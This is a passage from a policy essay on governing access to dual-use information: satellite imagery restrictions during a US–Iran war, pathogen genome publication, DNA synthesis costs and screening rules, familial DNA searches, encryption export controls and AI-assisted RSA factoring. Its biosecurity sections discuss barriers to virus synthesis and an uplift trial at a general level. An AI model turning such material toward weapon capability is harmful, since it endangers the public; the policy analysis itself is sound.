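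Planet reopened much of its archive at the start of July. *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) puts the release at about 250,000 images, which showed damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites. On 11 November the *New York Times* published an opinion video by the researcher Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs about what the public loses when companies block satellite images. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises their argument that the restrictions had spread across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where the United States does not officially have troops. *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026), which also draws on Ballinger and Toombs, says Planet had only partly restored service to the region by then.

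People disagree about the motive. Officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using commercial pictures to choose targets. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted that worry but told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem", and suspected that embarrassment explained the rest. Lair's argument works well for ships, aircraft and troops, which move, but less well for buildings and fixed radars, where a three-week-old picture may still show an attacker whether the last strike worked.

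### Who supplied the pictures instead

Iran had arranged its own supply of satellite imagery before the war. Johnson, Andringa and colleagues (2026) found in *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases*, a *Financial Times* investigation, that the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought a satellite from China in 2024, after its launch, and had also bought access to another Chinese firm's ground stations. Iran may have used the satellite to prepare a strike on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 14 March. The French research institute Ifri (2026) identifies the satellite as TEE-01B, built by Chang Guang Satellite Technology and officially declared as civilian, for uses such as farming and city mapping. Ifri says more definitely that Iran used it both to pick targets and to assess the damage afterwards.

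In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies over images of this kind. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* accuses The Earth Eye of giving Iran satellite imagery during the war, and MizarVision of publishing pictures that detailed American military activity. An editorial by the government broadcaster VOA says the third company, Chang Guang, photographed American and allied bases at Iran's request. Chang Guang operates China's largest commercial satellite fleet, and according to the Hudson Institute, the State Department had already accused it in 2025 of helping Yemen's Houthis target ships. These accusations come from a government at war with Iran, but the newspaper's findings are consistent with them.

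It is unclear whose satellites took MizarVision's pictures, which makes them weaker evidence of Chinese supply. Chinese state media had reported that the company used images from Planet. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Planet replied that MizarVision is not a customer and that the wartime pictures did not come from Planet's satellites. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities, and Airbus did not respond.

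Foreign companies did supply other buyers. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places once American companies stopped, according to Militarnyi. CJR found journalists buying images from Airbus, for a few hundred dollars each, and from resellers in South Korea, Australia and Germany. The *Washington Post* used images that Iran had released, checked them against older Planet images and lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

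These substitutes were worse for journalists than what they had lost. Foreign companies could match the sharpness of Planet's pictures but not its daily coverage, which had let investigators notice events they weren't looking for. Reporters who bought single images had to know where to look. Iran's own satellite can't photograph everywhere each day either, so the restrictions may have denied Iran some extra views. But as of May, CJR knew of no evidence that Iran had used any American company's pictures, while reporters, aid groups and researchers had clearly lost access.

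### Licensing power and buying power

By 2026 the government's licensing power was of little use for this purpose. The government could not have ordered a Tier 1 company to stop. It could have ordered Tier 2 and 3 companies to stop, but the 2020 rules limit such orders to the smallest area and shortest period necessary, which is hard to reconcile with a blackout of several countries with no end date. A voluntary request avoided both problems.

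The request carried weight because it came from the US government. Columbro cites Ballinger's argument in the *New York Times* that these companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% last year, faster than any other part of the company. Foreign competition does not weaken this influence the way it weakens a licence, because Planet could lose some newspapers and commodity traders to Airbus and still gain overall by satisfying the Pentagon.

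Buying power also worked against an ally in 2025. When President Trump paused aid to Ukraine, the government immediately cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that Washington had paid for. Buying power was much less effective against Iran, because Iran was getting its images from companies that did not sell to the Pentagon. The United States can also influence suppliers without buying from them. In July, Copernicus, a public European programme, delayed its images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours at Washington's request. According to Columbro, this is the only such case so far.

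Using this influence gives customers a reason to leave. After Ukraine lost access, companies such as Vantor saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites. Companies and governments across Europe, Asia and the Middle East are expected to launch more than 1,000 imaging satellites in the coming years (The National, 2026). According to Abdel-Ghani, the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives has asked defence and intelligence officials to draw up new rules for satellite firms with government contracts. If those officials write restrictions into the contracts, American companies will be paid to accept them this time, but will again face limits that their foreign competitors do not.

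## Genomic data: open sequences and cheap synthesis moved the bottleneck

A virus's published genetic sequence is as useful to a laboratory after twenty years as on the first day, whereas satellite pictures go out of date, so a company can gain something by holding back new ones. For work on pathogens, the scarce input used to be a physical sample, which published sequences partly replaced. For human DNA, governments limited what police databases could hold, while consumer databases grew up beside them.

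### From samples to sequences

For most of the twentieth century, a laboratory that wanted to study a dangerous virus had to get it from a patient, an animal or another laboratory. Governments therefore controlled samples. The strictest controls apply to smallpox. After vaccination eradicated the disease, the World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the variola virus that causes it. American law also requires permission to hold any "select agent", a pathogen or toxin that officials consider a severe threat.

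Sequencing a virus sample produces a file containing the virus's genome, its full set of genetic instructions, written in four letters that stand for chemical bases. Scientists have deposited such files in public databases since the early 1980s. DNA synthesis is the reverse process, in which a company can make physical DNA from a sequence that a customer types in.

In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus without any existing virus, using its published sequence and DNA bought from a supplier. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the result did not surprise virologists. The sequence had been public since 1981, and scientists had shown soon afterwards that a DNA copy of the genome could produce the virus. But the work showed policymakers that guarding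 samples of a virus was not enough to control access to it. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, described it as a warning.

The 1918 influenza virus was a harder case because no laboratory had ever held a sample, and scientists did not isolate any human influenza virus until the 1930s. Jeffery Taubenberger's group spent years piecing the 1918 genome together from victims' preserved tissue. In October 2005, *Nature* published the last part of the sequence and *Science* published an account of the reconstructed virus. A new federal biosecurity advisory board had reviewed the work shortly beforehand and unanimously supported publication. Supporters of publication expected the sequence to show why the virus had killed so many people, and to help health agencies recognise a similar strain and prepare vaccines. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing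 it was "extremely foolish", and compared the genome to the design of a weapon.

Both sides had a point, but the decision they disagreed about was irreversible. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) includes the reconstruction among the episodes that showed existing safeguards could fail.

Smallpox seemed safer because its genome is much larger than that of polio or influenza, and experts had considered viruses of its family infeasible to synthesise. In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no government regulates. Epstein and colleagues write that many molecular biologists could do the work, and that the same strategy would probably apply to smallpox. Congress had anticipated this in 2004, when it made unauthorised synthesis of the variola virus a crime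 punishable by 25 years to life in prison. That law punishes the act regardless of who holds the sequence, so it does not depend on keeping any input scarce.

A sequence is only a partial substitute for a sample. Many pathogens occur in nature, and some biosecurity specialists stress that there are other ways to obtain them. Sequences made the greatest difference for pathogens whose samples were rarest, such as an extinct strain of influenza or a virus held in only two buildings. Controlling access to samples had worked best for these same pathogens.

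### What synthetic DNA costs

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the poliovirus work at more than $10 per base pair, the usual unit of length for double-stranded DNA. By 2014 GenScript, which claimed to be the world's largest seller of synthetic genes, reported a price of $0.34, according to *On DNA and Transistors*, a post by the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson.

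This year GenScript advertises $0.15 per base. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* lists entry rates from four vendors in August 2026, ranging from $0.07 to $0.15. BioBricks is a marketing site, but Elegen, a Californian manufacturer not on its list, also announced a minimum of $0.07 in January. Long or difficult sequences may cost more.

Measured this way, the price has fallen by a factor of about 70 to 140 since 2002, mostly before 2014. Carlson thought GenScript's 2014 figure was too high and suspected that it counted both strands of the DNA. If he was right, $0.17 would be the fairer figure, and the company's price has hardly changed in twelve years. Baum and colleagues describe a more than thousandfold fall, which is hard to reconcile with the list prices for genes.

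*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), compares costs for a whole genome. Synthesising poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000. The earlier figure may include more than materials, so the ratio is rough. Even so, the cost has fallen from an amount that would have stopped most people to one that would stop very few. Further price cuts will change who can afford the DNA much less than the cuts of the first decade did.

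### Skill, equipment and testing

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for what people learn by doing or watching others and cannot easily get from written instructions. When the US government first issued guidance on synthetic DNA in 2010, sceptics argued that tacit knowledge remained an important barrier to misuse, however easy sequences were to get and however cheap synthesis became.

The best direct evidence is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. They were randomly assigned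 either to have access to the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off, or to use only the internet.

| | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore fits the data better than no benefit, although both groups rated YouTube more helpful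 than any single model.

The trial is more informative about novices than about AI. Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a stocked laboratory that a real novice would have to find and pay for. Some of the tasks were also simplified, and nobody had to combine them into a single project. On the other hand, participants could not ask an expert for help or study at home. Much stronger models have come out since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

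The trial also does not describe people who already have training. Baum and colleagues estimate that the number of people with the skills to assemble a virus has grown from dozens in 2002 to many thousands. These people still need suitable equipment and a way to test what they have made, since a correct sequence does not establish that a virus works. Testing is a larger obstacle for a newly designed virus than for a known one, because nobody has observed how the new one behaves.

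### Control moves to the DNA order

Making a virus requires several inputs at once, so the number of people who can do it cannot exceed the number who can get the scarcest input. If a hundred laboratories hold samples and a sequence then becomes available to everyone, the capability spreads only until some other input runs short. This displacement of the bottleneck makes a control on the old input largely irrelevant, but it also gives governments a new input to control, which may be easier or harder to guard.

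For viruses, the bottleneck moved to the order for synthetic DNA. Unlike a sequence file, synthetic DNA is a physical product that a company makes for a named customer, so each order shows who wants which sequence. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, finds that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical assets because information is so much harder to govern. IFP counts only about 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, far fewer than the number of people who can download a genome but many more than the two smallpox laboratories. Of these companies, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

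Screening software compares an order with a database of dangerous sequences, and a specialist reviews any match. The synthesis company also checks the customer's identity and, for a sensitive order, the reason for it. A list of dangerous sequences is itself dangerous, and customers do not want outsiders to read their orders. Baum and colleagues therefore built SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with the list in encrypted form so that neither side reveals its data. They ran it on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies had made. More than 99% of the sequences passed, and every sequence it refused was closely related to a listed hazard.

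Companies began screening before any government asked them to. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be harmless, delivered to a house in London, which showed the industry that a real incident could damage its reputation. Five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common checks. The United States issued guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first from any national government.

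Cheap DNA made these voluntary checks harder to sustain. Epstein and colleagues note that as prices fell, each order brought in less revenue to pay for a specialist's time. A company that skipped the checks could also undercut one that did them. IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost of vetting a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, so expense may become less of an excuse. But companies would still be paying for a benefit that goes to the public.

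This explains why manufacturers have asked for regulation. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in an open letter calling for a legal requirement (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Large firms can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench the large firms.

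### The law in 2026

The first binding American rule, a framework issued in April 2024, required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screened orders. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, describes it on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework grew out of the Biden order that introduced the compute threshold, so its future became uncertain when that order was revoked. In May 2025, another order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

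The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy will take full effect in October 2027. Grant recipients must then buy from certified suppliers, which must use NIST-verified screening software, check their customers, report concerning orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

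The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. These could move the bottleneck again, from a few hundred companies to every laboratory with a machine. The policy requires the machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The government is trying to build this control into the machines before they become common.

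The policy does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, and a later president can change it. Two bipartisan bills, one in each chamber of Congress, would extend screening to the whole American market. Elsewhere, most measures to make screening compulsory are still in draft.

| Jurisdiction | Position on screening |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on buyers with federal life-science funding, in full from October 2027 |
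| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | Mandatory screening proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | A bill would require it, but has stalled over rules on genetic modification |
| China | No national rule, though some of the largest companies say they screen |

Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to affect foreign companies too. US buyers account for perhaps 30% to 40% of purchases, and a foreign company that wants their business has to comply. As with satellite images, the rules have little influence on a supplier that does not need American customers.

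People disagree about how much partial screening helps. Baum and colleagues report that members of the industry consortium handle an estimated 80% of global synthesis. IFP's target is 80% of companies, which is much more demanding because a few large firms do most of the business. IFP argues that even partial screening deters people who cannot tell which suppliers take part, and compares this with a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars carried it. Yet in IFP's own model of DNA screening, low coverage has almost no benefit and results improve rapidly only above 50% or 60%, so the car example is a poor guide to how much screening is enough. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, so these estimates also rest on assumptions about how an attacker would behave.

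Even supporters of screening DNA synthesis orders do not expect it to remain the best control indefinitely. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) welcome the new policy but accept that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They write for Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds screening work and whose staff wrote the IFP guide. Sentinel is starting a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens, which returns some of the effort to physical samples after two decades of attention to synthetic DNA.

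### Leaving viruses out of biological AI models

The Arc Institute in California and its partners tried to create a new data bottleneck with Evo 2, an AI model they released in 2025 and trained on about nine trillion bases of DNA from across the tree of life. They excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so that the model would be poor at working with them. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, and IFP reports that researchers have since used Evo 2 to design working ones. Developers can evidently exclude one class of data without making a model useless for related research.

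This exclusion is the kind of filter that Hausenloy and colleagues want developers to apply to training data. Tests have generally found that such exclusions weaken a model's performance on the omitted material but do not reliably remove the capability. The omitted genomes also remain in public databases, so excluding them restricts a particular model but cannot make the data scarce again.

Proposals for graded access deal with data that scientists have not yet published. In *Science* in 2026, Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues suggested a scale of "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open, but stricter access rules would apply to a small class of new results that connect a pathogen's genes to dangerous properties such as how easily it spreads. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats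 biological data governance as part of prevention, alongside DNA screening and controls on biological AI tools.

Restricting new experimental results is more promising than restricting old genomes. Producing new results takes laboratories, money and skilled staff, so a rival cannot reproduce them as cheaply as Clearview collected faces. Officials would also set the terms before publication, much as Congress set terms for private satellites before any existed. But a single leak would undo the restriction, and a government with its own laboratories could repeat the experiments. Access rules would also slow researchers who want the same results for vaccines, and vaccine research was the main argument for publishing the 1918 genome.

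### How relatives identify a person

Human DNA identifies people even when they have never given a sample, because relatives share long stretches of it. Full siblings share about half of their DNA. For cousins, the average share is

(1/2)^(2n+1)

where *n* is 1 for first cousins, 2 for second cousins and so on. First cousins share an eighth and third cousins about 0.8%. That is a small fraction of a very long text, and a test that reads hundreds of thousands of positions can often find it.

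Police databases record less of a person's DNA. The FBI's national system holds profiles from convicted offenders, arrested people and crime scenes, and a standard profile records 20 positions. This is enough to match a person to DNA from a crime scene, and sometimes to suggest a parent or sibling, but not a distant cousin. The law also limits whose DNA police may store, and Maryland forbids them to search the state's database for relatives.

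Consumer databases avoided both limits. Millions of people sent saliva to ancestry companies, and some uploaded their results to GEDmatch, a free site for finding relatives. In 2018 investigators in California identified the "Golden State Killer" without needing a larger police database. They compared crime-scene DNA with profiles on genealogy sites, found distant cousins of the unknown man, and worked through family trees to Joseph DeAngelo, who later pleaded guilty to the murders.

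In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Yaniv Erlich and colleagues measured how widely this could work. Using 1.28 million profiles from MyHeritage, the ancestry company where Erlich was chief science officer, they estimated that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. To get from a third cousin to the person, a genealogist has to trace the great-great-grandparents they share and then those ancestors' descendants, which might produce about 850 candidates. Erlich and colleagues calculated that knowing the person's sex, approximate age and rough location would reduce the list to fewer than 20.

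A short calculation shows why a small database reaches so many people. Suppose someone has 200 cousins close enough to detect, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being in the database. The probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^200

This is about 63% if the database covers 0.5% of the population, and about 98% if it covers 2%. Real families don't fit this calculation exactly, because relatives often take tests together and coverage is lower in groups that buy fewer tests. But Erlich and colleagues also concluded that a database covering about 2% of a population could provide a third-cousin match for nearly everyone in that population. Refusing to take part therefore gives a person little protection once a few relatives have joined.

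Rules came after police had begun these searches. In 2019 GEDmatch began to exclude its users from police searches unless they opted in, though a Florida judge soon approved a warrant to search the whole site. A Justice Department policy from the same year limits the method mainly to violent crimes and unidentified remains, and only after an ordinary database search has failed. Maryland has required a judge's approval since 2021. These rules restrict police in ordinary cases but leave the databases in place.

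Federal rules on bulk genomic data are meant instead to keep Americans' DNA from foreign governments. Since April 2025, a Justice Department regulation has prohibited most transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies linked to them, access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. The rule also covers data with names removed, which is sensible because people can easily be re-identified through their relatives. It exempts some federally funded research and regulated clinical trials. Also in April 2025, the National Institutes of Health stopped institutions in those countries from using its controlled-access databases.

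These limits cannot recover data that has already left the country or that volunteers have made public. They may still work better than limits on face photographs, because DNA samples, unlike photographs, can't be scraped from the web. A foreign government that wants new data on Americans has to get it from someone who holds the files or the samples. The regulation covers both, including blood and tissue that a laboratory could sequence.

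## Encryption: published knowledge and fixed key lengths

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments worried about face search, sharp satellite pictures and virus genomes because users could harm other people with them. Most people use encryption to protect themselves, but the US government restricted its export because it defeats surveillance. People always disagreed about whether that made it dangerous. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, stood to lose sources if strong ciphers spread, but banks and shops could not safely do business online without them. Vermeer recounts that in 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages.

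Americans could use any cipher they liked at home, but companies could generally sell mass-market software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that until 1996 products with longer keys were on the US Munitions List, the government's list of controlled military goods. Public knowledge of how to write strong encryption software already worked against this control, as did keeping the limit at 40 bits while computers got faster.

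### Keys and exhaustive search

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If there is no shortcut for breaking a cipher, an attacker has to try half of the possible keys, on average, to find the right one. Each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Strong encryption was therefore never expensive in the way that a large telescope is. A programmer who knew how to write the weak version could also write the strong one.

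### How the knowledge got out

Before the 1970s, encryption in the United States was almost entirely a government matter. Two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret key in advance, which is impractical for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography. Each person makes one key public and keeps a matching key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

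Mathematicians working for British intelligence had found the main ideas a few years earlier. Their employer kept the work secret until 1997, but outsiders still made the same discovery.

The NSA first tried to slow research on cryptography by asking the National Science Foundation to stop funding it, without success. An NSA employee then warned the organisers of an engineering conference that their papers might break arms-export rules, and the resulting publicity led to hearings in Congress. From 1979 the agency was more open and discussed its concerns with universities. Vermeer regards this as the most successful period of the policy, because researchers accepted that some review of their work was legitimate. That agreement broke down as businesses began to need encryption and felt that the government was leaving them out of its decisions.

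In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, nobody could have recalled the program.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers could be exported freely, but that a disk with the same code needed a licence. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the following year. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them. The export rules slowed copying but could not prevent it without censoring books.

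Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court in 1995, after officials said he needed an export licence to publish an encryption method. He argued that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the decision by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The case increased the pressure on the government but did not produce a binding precedent.

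Building encryption from published knowledge took far fewer resources than Clearview's re-collection of faces, because a foreign programmer needed only a textbook and some time. Unlike someone who downloads a virus genome, the programmer needed no other scarce input, so no new bottleneck replaced the old one.

### Foreign products

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey for George Washington University, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and 512 foreign companies that made or distributed them. Britain made the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used strong ciphers, with keys longer than 56 bits. An earlier survey, in December 1997, had found 656 products from 29 countries.

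Some of the strong ciphers were also invented abroad. At least 54 products used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, and Mitsubishi was selling products built on its own 128-bit design. This was foreign availability, as with satellite images, but a software company needed far less money than a satellite operator.

These counts have limits. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, so better searching may explain some of the growth. They also counted products rather than customers. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, but a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had warned that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed, and found that American software still dominated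 world markets.

The German company Brokat is better evidence that American firms lost customers because of the controls. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so Brokat supplied it, and within about four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, but according to the government advisers whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, the company used it to win customers and then sold them other banking software.

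### The 40-bit limit

The rule's fixed key length would have caused trouble even if nobody abroad had written a cipher. Using late-1995 prices, Blaze and colleagues estimated how long various attackers would need to find a key. They assumed programmable chips that anyone could buy for the cheaper options and custom-designed chips for the others.

| Attacker's spending | Type of chip | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key |
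|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Programmable | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Custom | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted looser export rules, had paid for the meeting that produced these estimates. But actual attacks confirmed the figures for 40-bit keys. French students had already broken the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's browser in a few days, using idle university computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 workstations and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

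Keys of 56 bits lasted slightly longer. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, used keys of this length. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so an average search would have taken about four and a half days, more than thirty times as long as the estimate for $300,000 of custom chips. The estimate's error made little difference to the debate, because the same machine could have found a 40-bit key in about six seconds.

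Blaze and colleagues also worked out how long a given key would stay safe. They assumed that the computing power available for a fixed price doubles every 18 months. One doubling cancels one bit of key length, so *b* extra bits keep an attacker out for

1.5 × *b* years

The 16 extra bits in a 56-bit key therefore add 24 years of protection over a 40-bit key. Protection for 20 years takes about 14 extra bits. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues thought keys needed at least 75 bits to protect against a rich company or an intelligence agency, so they recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

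DES nevertheless fell only three years after the French students broke a 40-bit key. The 24 years apply only if the attacker's budget stays the same, but the students had spent nothing, while the foundation spent nearly a quarter of a million dollars on purpose-built chips. A fixed limit can therefore fail much sooner than the doubling rule suggests if an attacker spends more.

The ideal limit for the NSA was a key length that it could break and others could not, but the range of such lengths was narrow. By the same estimates, an agency with $300 million of custom chips could find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds, and a company with $10 million of them could find it in 6 minutes. That 30-fold difference is equivalent to about five bits of key length, or seven years of hardware progress. The agency's lead over a small business with $10,000 was about 22 bits, but a 40-bit limit was so low that the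 small business could break the keys too.

This control also became stricter over time, although the rule did not change. When the government and the software industry agreed on 40 bits in 1992, foreign customers got a cipher that would at least stop most criminals, but within a few years a student could break it. The permitted product had become much less useful, so customers had more reason to buy from companies like Brokat. Limits on exports of fast computers had a related problem in the same decade because they also used a fixed number.

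### From Clipper to the rules of January 2000

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to offer stronger encryption with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a key to each chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. The administration accepted that customers needed strong encryption and tried to preserve surveillance through access to the keys.

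Few people wanted Clipper. Its cipher was secret, so outside experts could not examine it freely, and foreign buyers had no reason to trust a telephone to which the American government held a key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access to it. Clipper also competed with products that gave the government no such access, which the government had not banned in the United States.

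Officials then tied the idea to exports. In late 1996 the administration moved most encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they filed plans to build "recovery" features that would give the authorities a way to get the key. Government advisers later complained that this had damaged trust in American products, because foreign competitors and even governments were telling customers that all American products had a back door.

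The administration dropped the recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, and in September 1999 it announced a much broader relaxation. The new rules, issued on 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

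It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, because the DES machine, the foreign products and the Bernstein ruling all came within about a year of the announcement. Congress was also considering bills to loosen the controls, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved one of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. None of the bills became law. The controls had already weakened for anyone willing to download PGP or buy from Germany, so the new rules changed very little for them.

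### Weak ciphers that outlived the rule

American companies had built the weak export-grade option into products and standards so that one program could serve customers everywhere. A browser and a website agreed on the strongest cipher both were allowed to use. After 2000 almost nobody needed the export-grade option, but many websites left it switched on.

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker on the network make a modern browser and website use export-grade encryption. This encryption relied on short, 512-bit keys for RSA, a public-key system devised in 1977. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. Factoring a 512-bit number took a team of researchers several months in 1999, but by 2015 it took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. A related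 flaw, Logjam, came to light in May 2015 and affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

Vermeer gives an even later example from 2023, when researchers found a deliberately weakened cipher in TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries. TETRA is a European standard, so American rules were not the only cause of this legacy. Engineers had weakened these systems to comply with controls aimed at foreigners, and decades later the weaknesses also put the public at risk in the countries that had imposed the controls.

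### The factoring records of 2026

RSA keys are much longer than the keys of ordinary ciphers because factoring is far quicker than trying every possibility. In 1991 the company that owned RSA published a set of numbers as a challenge, to see how large a number people could factor. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that the 2020 record used tens of thousands of machines and free, open-source software. That record stood for more than six years, then was broken twice in September 2026.

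| Number | Size | Date | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | About 2,700 years on one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | About 13.5 years on one GPU |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | About 30 years on one GPU |

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored a larger number, RSA-896, using the company's AI model, Claude, and idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on these graphics processors, which are also used to train AI, and the work took ten days on up to 2,048 of them. Weis (2026) gives the two primes in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

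The software and the chips had both been available for years, and only the skilled work of fitting one to the other had been missing. AI made that work much cheaper. The mathematical method was no faster than before. Published knowledge can therefore become more useful long after publication, with no new disclosure, as the expertise needed to apply it gets easier to obtain.

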